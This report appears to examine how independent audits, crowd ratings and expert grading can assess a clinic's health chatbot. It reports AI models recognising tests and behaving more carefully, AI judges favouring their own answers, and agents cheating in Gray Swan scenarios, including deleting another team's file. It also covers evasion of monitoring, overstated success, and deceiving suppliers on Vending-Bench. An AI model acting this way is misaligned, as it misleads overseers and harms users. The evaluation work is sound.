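Short deadlines are probably the most serious practical weakness of current audits. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. Evaluators lose part of that time to technical problems when developers limit how many questions they can send, change the model halfway through a test, or replace it with a weaker version because servers are busy.

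A contract can limit lost time by starting the audit period only when the auditor's access works, and by extending the deadline if the developer changes the model. The report should state how many working days the auditor had, because finding no serious failures means much less after four days than after four months.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years.

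Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true share, based on the repeat measurements, was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants in turn cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

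This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and could compare each auditor's readings with the true values. But they changed several things together, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the auditors' source of pay from that of the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than most claims about AI, since a second technician can measure the same chimney. For the clinic, the nearest equivalent to a repeat measurement is to have other pharmacists regrade 50 of the replies without seeing the first grades.

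Leading AI developers still mostly choose their own auditors. AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the findings, but an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even on a fixed fee. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. Payment by the customer is the easiest of these to arrange today, and the clinic can pay for an audit itself.

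Other industries also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. At 15%, an auditor doing a $600,000 job would need an annual income of at least $4 million. Many specialist AI evaluators are small nonprofits, so a strict limit could exclude some of the most knowledgeable ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher threshold. The auditor should at least disclose what percentage of its income comes from the client.

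Selling other services to the same client can also compromise an auditor's independence. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A firm that helped design a chatbot's safeguards should not audit them.

### Conflicts of interest that AEF-1 can miss

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and its checklist includes a question about whether any of their staff also currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question does not cover someone who left the company last month, recently consulted for it or is considering a job offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

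He cites METR's November study as an example, because METR could truthfully answer "no" despite one team member's job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed those talks elsewhere in its report, so the case shows a poorly worded question more than a concealed interest. But a less scrupulous evaluator could give the same answer without disclosing the talks anywhere.

AEF-1 also forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator. It does not explicitly forbid control by that developer's competitors, although it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire as an example. OpenAI named the company as an outside assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced its work, but a reader would want to know about the investment before relying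 on Goodfire's verdict on OpenAI.

Auditors' donors and personal networks can raise similar doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Such ties might make an auditor too severe, and hopes of a job at the developer might make one too lenient. A commissioner can ask auditors to disclose all jobs, consulting, investments, donations and job discussions from the past four years that involved the developer or its competitors, and can bar anyone with a serious conflict from leading the audit.

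An auditor who accepts no money still usually needs the developer's permission to audit its systems again. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after critical findings. Neither would require a developer to invite a critic back, though a law or a long contract could.

### The right to publish and the follow-up

An auditor without the right to publish may produce an honest report that nobody outside the company reads. The company and the auditor should agree on publication rights in the contract before the work begins, when neither knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It would also let evaluators speak directly to the company's board.

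A developer should still have a chance to correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting fixed points at which it can comment on the draft and keeping a record of its comments. For the clinic, the contract might give the developer 30 days to correct facts and request redactions, after which the auditor may publish with or without the developer's agreement. The auditor should state how much the developer removed and whether any of it affects the conclusions, as METR did in its work on Anthropic.

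If the developer refuses to hand over something important, the auditor should say so in the report and draw an unfavourable conclusion unless the developer had a good reason. Financial auditors already qualify their opinions in this way.

After the report, someone has to fix the faults, and someone else has to test the fixes with new questions, because a chatbot trained on the 12 questions it failed will pass those without necessarily handling others any better. The report should also state when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a certificate lapse automatically when the model, its safety settings or the way people access it changes materially.

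Between full audits, the clinic could run 100 new questions a month and investigate if five or more replies lack a warning. This check would have about a 98% chance of catching an update that pushed the failure rate up to 10% in the first month, but only an 18% chance if the rate rose to 3%. It is an inexpensive way to detect sudden breakdowns, but it cannot replace the full audit.

### Few auditors, and fewer with their own equipment

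Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable AI systems. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. With so few auditors, a commissioner may have little choice of whom to hire, and one group's mistaken method can affect many reports.

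Evaluators who can design a test may still be unable to run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, users or institutions. For each, they recorded who decided what to test, who controlled the computers, money and access to models, and how independently the African participants could work.

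African teams led the design of eight projects, two of which were reviews that did not run any models. Of the other six, only two also controlled their own resources, and the researchers rated only those two as highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a charitable grant, and the South African SAfriSenti team used its university's hardware and volunteers. The other four depended at least partly on free credits or short-term access, and the researchers rated their independence as partial.

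Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions. Still, the cases show that a lack of money for computers is not always the obstacle to independence. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but its African co-authors collected images and had no part in the design or analysis.

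In three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain this division of work. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

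In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice its errors had little control over it. Adan and colleagues cannot show that this lack of control caused the errors, but the risk is clear. If a clinic's patients speak Kiswahili, its auditor should have Kiswahili-speaking pharmacists who can change the marking rules as well as translate the questions.

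A useful test of an auditor's independence is whether it could repeat the audit next year without help from the developer or the cloud provider, and few could. None of the eight African evaluations that Adan and colleagues could compare with AEF-1 documented all of its minimum conditions, and they doubt that many academic evaluations elsewhere would.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit assumes that a system behaves the same way for an auditor as for everyone else. Some AI models can detect that they are probably being tested, because test questions are often tidier or more contrived than real ones. A model that then behaves more carefully or hides an ability will look safer than it is.

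The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the model in February 2026. The model had remarked on being evaluated so often in early tests that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further work.

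That decision was more responsible than publishing a reassuring number. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour because of it. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the results are sound.

Auditors can reduce the problem by using realistic material. The clinic could supply real patients' questions with identifying details removed, and the auditor could enter them through the ordinary app. The auditor can then compare failures in the test with failures in a random sample of actual conversations. If the chatbot omits the warning in 1% of test replies but 4% of comparable real ones, the test has understated the failure rate, whether because the model recognised that it was being tested or because the questions were too easy. The comparison requires the developer's or the clinic's logs,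 which is another reason to settle access early.

### New York's law on hiring software

A legal duty to hold audits does little if companies can decide for themselves that it does not apply. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias each year and to publish a summary. The main measure is

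impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does so. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

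Fewer than 5% of these employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that a recruiter's involvement exempted them. Neither the investigators nor a job applicant could tell these cases from violations, which is a serious defect in a law meant to inform the public.

Enforcement was also weak. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

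A better rule would require every large employer to file a short statement. An employer that uses no covered tool would say so and explain why. Inspectors could then check a random sample of these statements, much as the technicians in Gujarat did.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

Most current promises to audit the leading AI developers are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired a month before they know what to check the controls against. All six companies are also looking for auditors at once, in a field that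 was very small at the start of the year.

| Rule | Status | What it requires about outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Binding | Developers must test their models, but the Act does not say that an outsider must do it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
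| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | They must publish how they use outside evaluators, but need not hire any |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Binding on employers that use covered tools | A yearly bias audit and a published summary |

The EU code is voluntary, but it still has some force because signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding Act. However, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Because there are so few auditors, the second exception could become a common excuse. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed.

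The AI Act lets providers of most of the high-risk systems it lists, including those that assess creditworthiness, carry out the required "conformity assessment" themselves. Fortune (2026) overstates the requirement by describing the assessment as external for high-risk uses such as lending and medical care. The clinic should find out whether its chatbot counts as a medical device, because AI that does is more likely to need assessment by an outside body.

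Self-assessment is common elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Ninety provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. The requirements for independence came mainly from existing rules on banking and data protection.

AI audits may become mandatory. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require them. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developers.

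The accord, the EU code and the two state laws mostly address severe and large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A developer could satisfy all of them without anyone testing whether its model warns patients about ibuprofen. The clinic will have to require this testing in its contract with the supplier, along with the auditor's right to publish.

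## Combining the three kinds of evidence

A clinic that has read the developers' system cards, collected patients' ratings and commissioned audits should first reject any chatbot that misses its safety limit, then use patients' ratings to choose among the rest. Averaging the scores can favor an unsafe chatbot. Suppose the clinic's limit is that a chatbot may omit a necessary drug warning in no more than 2% of relevant conversations. Chatbot A omits one in 6% and chatbot B in 0.8%, but patients find 84% of A's answers useful and 76% of B's. Averaging the percentage of useful answers with the percentage of relevant conversations without an omission gives A 89.0 and B 87.6, so A ranks first even though its omission rate is three times the limit.

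### Dividing the work

Each group should answer the questions it is equipped to judge, which for patients means usefulness and for pharmacists means drug safety.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documents the version, settings and known faults; runs its own tests | Gives notice of every change, supplies logs and repairs faults |
| Patients and other users | Try the chatbot and say what confuses them | Rate usefulness and report faults |
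| Pharmacists | Write test questions and marking rules | Grade a random sample of real answers every quarter, without seeing the ratings |
| Auditor | Tests the finished service | Tests it again after major changes and checks the rating process |

The last task in the table is easy to forget. An auditor can draw its own random sample from the logs and compare it with the pharmacists' sample to check whether anyone left out awkward conversations. It can also send ten realistic complaints through the public form and time the replies, and recompute the published figures from the raw votes.

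The most useful check is to slip answers with known errors into the pharmacists' queue. If they catch 16 of 20, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real errors too, so a measured failure rate of 1.2% suggests a true rate of about 1.5%. With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.1%, so the clinic would need to plant more to be sure that the chatbot meets its 2% limit.

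### Correcting crowd ratings with a few expert labels

Patients can rate thousands of answers, but pharmacists can afford to grade only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines the two. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) uses it to correct AI-generated labels with a small number of human ones, and the arithmetic is the same for a crowd:

corrected estimate = crowd's approval rate on all answers + (experts' approval rate on the sample − crowd's approval rate on the sample)

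Suppose the crowd approves 82% of 10,000 answers. Experts then grade a random 400, with these results:

| | Experts approve | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd approves | 266 (66.5%) | 58 (14.5%) |
| Crowd rejects | 10 (2.5%) | 66 (16.5%) |

In the sample, the crowd approves 81% and the experts 69%, so the crowd is 12 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 82% + (69% − 81%) = 70%.

The margin of error has two parts, one from the crowd's votes and one from the correction:

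margin = 1.96 × √(C / N + D / n)

Here N is the 10,000 answers and n is the 400. C is the variance of the crowd's verdicts, 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. D is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts on the same answer. That difference is −1 when only the crowd approves, +1 when only the experts do, and 0 when they agree, so

D = 0.145 + 0.025 − (0.025 − 0.145)² = 0.1556

margin = 1.96 × √(0.1476 / 10,000 + 0.1556 / 400) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

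Without the crowd, the experts' 400 grades give an estimate of 69%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 400), or about 4.5 points. The crowd's ten thousand votes narrowed that margin by only 0.6 points. The experts could have matched that by grading about 130 more answers, which would cost about £520 at about £4 an answer for two pharmacists. For this purpose, the crowd's votes are worth buying only if they cost less than about 5p each.

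Even with a million votes, the margin would still be 3.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. The crowd adds little precision here because it disagrees with the experts on 17% of answers, even though 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.56 look respectable.

| Approved only by the crowd | Approved only by experts | Total disagreement | Margin of error | Expert labels needed for the same margin without a crowd |
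|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 2.4 points | 1,480 |
| 14.5% | 2.5% | 17% | 3.9 points | 530 |
| 18.5% | 6.5% | 25% | 4.8 points | 350 |

In the bottom row, including the crowd's ratings makes the estimate worse than using the experts' 400 grades alone. A common refinement avoids this by multiplying both of the crowd's approval rates by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the crowd's ratings are poor predictors of the experts' grades. In the main example, the best weight is about 0.66, and the estimate becomes 69.7%, give or take 3.7 points.

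The crowd may still be useful as a filter. Experts rejected 87% of the answers that the crowd rejected, compared with 18% of those it approved. Across all 10,000 answers, about 1,560 of the 1,800 that the crowd rejected are probably bad, as are about 1,470 of the 8,200 it approved. The rejected answers are therefore the best place for a developer to start looking for examples to repair, but the clinic can't treat the approved ones as safe.

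The correction works only if the experts' sample is random. If the pharmacists grade only answers that drew complaints, they will reject far more than usual, and the formula will make the estimate for all answers too harsh. They should also grade without seeing the crowd's verdicts, which might sway them. Collecting more crowd votes will not remove the pharmacists' own mistakes from the result.

### AI judges as cheap raters

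An AI judge can grade all 10,000 answers much faster than a crowd, and the clinic can correct the judge's grades with the same 400 expert labels and the same formula. An AI judge may be more accurate on pharmacology than most patients. If it disagrees with the pharmacists on only 5% of answers, the margin will fall to about 2.4 points.

Unlike patients, AI judges are biased toward their own writing. Arena reported on 30 September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those same answers. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, the model would choose them in 68%.

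Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that some of this preference may be deserved, since stronger models may favour their own answers because those answers are better. Earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where bias is hard to separate from good judgement. Human votes do not separate them reliably either, since people sometimes prefer a worse answer.

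The clinic can use the pharmacists' labels to tell the two explanations apart. It can have the judge grade 100 answers from the judge's own model and 100 from a rival, all of which the pharmacists rejected. If the judge approves 30 of its own model's answers and 15 of the rival's, the 15-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 11 points, so the judge probably applies a looser standard to its own model's mistakes.

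An evaluator should correct each chatbot's score separately. Suppose an AI judge approves 85% of its own model's answers and 80% of a rival's, while pharmacists approve 70% and 75%. The judge overrates its own model by 15 points and the rival by 5. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from both scores would leave the worse chatbot ahead. Crowd scores also need separate corrections, because one chatbot may write in a style that hides its errors better. Using a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison is an easy extra precaution, but the evaluator still needs expert labels.

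### How far to trust Arena's AutoEval

On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's rating before people have voted on it. Arena's *autoeval scores* describes the method. Arena trained a reward model, an AI model that gives each answer a score, on millions of human votes. AutoEval takes past prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both answers. It then turns the scores into a fraction of a vote:

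new model's share of the vote = 1 / (1 + e^(old answer's score − new answer's score))

If the new model's answer scores 1.2 and the old model's scores 0.8, the new model gets about 60% of a vote. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on other models and computes a rating in the usual way, in under an hour. It labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate every model released after that. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of its ratings fell well within the human ratings' margins of error. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the real gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

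Testing on later models was right because the reward model could not have learned from votes on them. The results are good enough for a developer to pick the best few of 20 candidates. They are less useful for deciding first place in Arena's text ranking, where the top two models were seven points apart in November.

Arena also reports that its text reward model predicts people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than general AI judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the newest models. This accuracy is no advantage when people vote for the wrong answer. If they overlook a missing ibuprofen warning, a model trained to imitate them will probably miss it too.

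Developers can also use such a reward model to train systems. Arena combined a reward based on five million votes with written criteria to train an image model, FLUX.2-dev, which then rose to second place in Arena's live ranking of image generators. This suggests that such training can produce images that voters prefer. But once a developer has trained a system on a reward model, a high score from that model is poor evidence of the system's quality, and the evaluator needs fresh human judgements.

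A new model has no human votes to calculate a correction from, so its margin of error has to come from earlier models. If an evaluator has automatic and human ratings for 40 earlier models, it can sort the 40 gaps between the two ratings from smallest to largest and use the 39th as a 95% margin. This works as long as the new model resembles the old ones. An unusually terse model, for example, could easily have a gap larger than the margin.

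### What triggers escalation, and who decides

The clinic should write down in advance which events need a response and give a named person the power to act, so that a pharmacist who finds a dangerous answer on a Saturday does not have to wait for a committee.

| Trigger | First step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One plausible report of advice that could seriously harm someone | The duty pharmacist asks 20 similar questions the same day | The duty pharmacist can block the topic at once; the head of patient safety decides when to lift the block |
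| The corrected approval rate falls by more than the margin of error in a quarter | The pharmacists look for a common cause in the answers they rejected | The head of patient safety |
| Patients' ratings rise sharply but the pharmacists' grades do not | The clinic checks for fake votes, longer answers or a more flattering tone | The manager of the ratings |
| The developer plans to change the model, its instructions or a filter | The clinic repeats the safety test with new questions | The head of patient safety, before patients get the new version |
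| The developer's results conflict with the auditor's | Each explains its tasks, definitions and marking rules; pharmacists regrade a shared sample | The clinic's board |

Under the first rule, if the fault appears in 10% of similar conversations, asking 20 questions has an 88% chance of reproducing it. If all 20 answers are good, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so the pharmacist should keep the report open and include more questions of that kind in the next test.

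For the second rule, if two quarterly estimates each have a margin of 3.9 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.5 points. A fall from 70% to 64% would therefore trigger a review. If nothing had really changed, the rule would give a false alarm in about one quarter out of 40, which is a reasonable false alarm rate for a rule meant to catch real declines.

The developer should decide how to repair a fault but should have no say in whether patients keep using the chatbot in the meantime. The auditor should advise and publish but not make that decision, because it would later have to audit its own choice.

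Someone also has to read every report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and complaints about a health chatbot would differ. But if the mix were similar, a clinic that received 100 reports a month would need to find about three severe ones among them.

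### Grok 4.7: two evaluations that seem to conflict

Combining evidence is harder when two outside evaluations seem to contradict each other. In October 2026, Arena placed Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers on its Alignment Index, which is based on a search for misconduct in the records of real agent sessions. Two months later, Gray Swan published a test in which the same model cheated in 50.9% of runs.

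*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) both report the second figure. They repeat the same measurement, so they count as one piece of evidence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the measure as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

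| | Arena Alignment Index | Gray Swan's cheating test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whatever users asked for in 90,000 sessions with 27 models | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times |
| What counts as a failure | Acting without permission, falsely attributing something to the user, or claiming to have finished unfinished work | Fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary |
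| Who grades | Almost certainly software for most sessions | Gray Swan, whose researchers also write the scenarios and keep them private |
| Main weakness | Many tasks offer little chance to misbehave | Few scenarios, which may be unlike a buyer's own work |

Arena's and Gray Swan's definitions overlap. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Arena might count that as unauthorised action. Ordinary users seldom give an agent a scoring system, so tampering with one would rarely come up on Arena. Falsely claiming that a user approved something fits Arena's definition better than Gray Swan's.

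Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if an agent cheated in either every run of a scenario or none, the margin of error for 25 scenarios would be about 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored well on Arena's index, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs (range 1.2% to 7.8%), so the two models clearly behaved differently on Gray Swan's tasks.

The difference in tasks can explain the conflict. A test of cheating has to offer a way to cheat, which many real requests do not. Suppose only 1% of Arena's sessions offered a way to cheat, and each model cheated in those sessions as often as in Gray Swan's test. Grok would then cheat in about 0.5% of all sessions and Opus in 0.04%. If both also had other failures in 1.8% of sessions, their totals would be about 2.3% and 1.8%. With Arena's roughly 3,300 sessions per model, this difference of 0.5 points would be smaller than its margin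 of error of about 0.7 points, so readers could not use the index to tell the two models apart.

The 1% is invented, but rates of this size are plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe overstatement of success about as often. A model with a bad habit can look ordinary if the situations that trigger it are rare.

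The contrast between Grok and Opus is less stark in a third test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes models running a simulated vending-machine business, starting with $500 and trying to make as much money as possible in a year. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Opus's good results elsewhere evidently do not guarantee that it will act honestly when its goal is profit.

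Arena and Gray Swan both sell private evaluations to developers, so readers cannot decide which one to believe based on their finances. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. There is no evidence that either company altered Grok's result.

Both results are probably accurate for the tasks they cover. Gray Swan's is more relevant to a buyer who wants to give an agent access to important files, because it measures what the agent does when a damaging shortcut is available. The Arena score isn't enough reason for a clinic to let Grok 4.7 change patients' records. The clinic could run Grok and Opus through the same 200 tasks with the same tools, leaving a shortcut in half of them, and have staff grade the records without knowing which model produced them. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the clinic would learn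 more from the pharmacists' sample than from either ranking.

### Programmes that combine several methods

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that evaluates applications in three ways. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer claims, red teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing studies how people use it under ordinary conditions. The pilot covered applications for discussing television programmes without giving away the plot, for planning meals, and for giving travel directions and information. NIST also developed an index that combines reviewers' labels with testers' impressions.

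The pilot was mainly a trial of the method, so it is not evidence that the combined index predicts harm in commercial products. For a health chatbot, three separate test results are more useful than the single index. A chatbot might answer the pharmacists' questions perfectly, fail when someone deliberately confuses it, and still be safe for most patients. The clinic would need to respond differently to each result.

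Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, run in 2025 by the AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator, paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that they had to choose risks to fit each application and that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand. Checking intermediate steps could reveal faults that weren't visible in the final output, and AI judges were useful but needed careful design and human checks. These findings fit the clinic's case, where a general medical exam would not show whether the app cuts off the end of a long warning. However, the organisations volunteered, so the pilot can't show how well the approach would work with a developer who resists testing.

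Gray Swan combines a crowd and specialists on a much larger scale. It holds public competitions to break AI models, then uses the attacks in its own tests. From 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

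The specialists can then try the same attacks on every new model. But this requires many willing attackers, and Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 competitions. A clinic could adopt the idea cheaply by turning each confirmed complaint into ten new test questions.

### An audit system that includes civil society

So far, the clinic, the developer and a hired auditor have set all the questions. Patients' groups, academics and journalists may want to ask about harms that those three did not consider. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proposes a European audit system in which such outsiders work alongside companies' own auditors, contractors and regulators.

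Audits differ partly in purpose. A company's own assessment, or one by its contractor, usually checks whether a system meets set requirements. A system can meet those requirements and still treat some people badly. Researchers and civil-society groups tend to investigate particular harms after a system is in use. Hartmann and colleagues cite Rotterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, which was biased against immigrants.

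The main obstacle is access to data and models. Hartmann and colleagues found that the European Union's Digital Services Act gave approved researchers a way to get data from large platforms, but the AI Act gave researchers and civil society no equivalent right. They want the AI Act to provide access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act to give journalists and nonprofits access to platform data.

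The proposal would make outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill. It would also give more people access to sensitive data, which is a serious objection when the data are patients' conversations. A secure system that lets approved researchers analyze the conversations without copying them would reduce the risk, but someone would have to pay for it. A right of access also would not give a small charity the staff to use it.

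Hartmann and colleagues warn about "audit washing", in which a company uses a friendly contractor's approval to improve its reputation. Outside researchers make this harder because the company did not choose them. They can also be biased, for example toward newsworthy results, so they should publish their criteria and methods, as any auditor should.

Without waiting for a change in the law, a clinic can let a patients' group write a fifth of the test questions, give the group the pharmacists' grades, and state in the contract that the group may publish its own interpretation. If many patients speak Kiswahili, for example, the group may ask whether the warning is still clear in that language long before anyone at the developer does.

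### How private tests might change developers' behaviour

Evaluations also influence what developers build next. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes an October 2026 simulation of this effect by researchers at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The simulation includes six AI developers, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Either AI models or fixed rules make the organisations' strategic decisions, depending on the run, while the customers always follow fixed rules.

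Each developer has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A test gives each ability a weight, so that, apart from random error,

score = sum over the six abilities of (weight in the test × developer's ability)

Customers' satisfaction also depends on a system's abilities, weighted by what customers need. A developer that learns which abilities raise its score will invest in those, and the score will rise above satisfaction if customers need something else. The published score can also never fall, so one lucky result can raise it permanently.

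The gap between score and satisfaction was smaller on tests whose questions and weights were kept private than on public tests in most cases, but larger in a few. The difference depended on which abilities the private version weighted more heavily.

For example, suppose a developer scores 90 for reasoning and 60 for communication, and its customers care 30% about reasoning and 70% about communication. Their satisfaction is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69.

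| Weight on reasoning in the test | Weight on communication | Score | Gap above satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (public version) | 50% | 75 | 6 |
| 30% (private version that matches customers' needs) | 70% | 69 | 0 |
| 70% (private version that favours reasoning) | 30% | 81 | 12 |

Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them, but the questions may still be the wrong ones. The simulation's creators set the customers' needs by hand and assumed that scores are simple weighted sums, so the gaps partly reflect those choices. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, and its results are not a reason to publish a private test.

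The clinic can check the hypothesis on its own chatbot by keeping half of its test questions private and comparing scores on both halves with the pharmacists' grades of real conversations over a year. If scores on the public half rise faster than those grades, the developer may be training on the questions. If scores on both halves rise and the grades do not, the questions probably no longer resemble what patients ask, and the clinic should replace them with questions from recent conversations.
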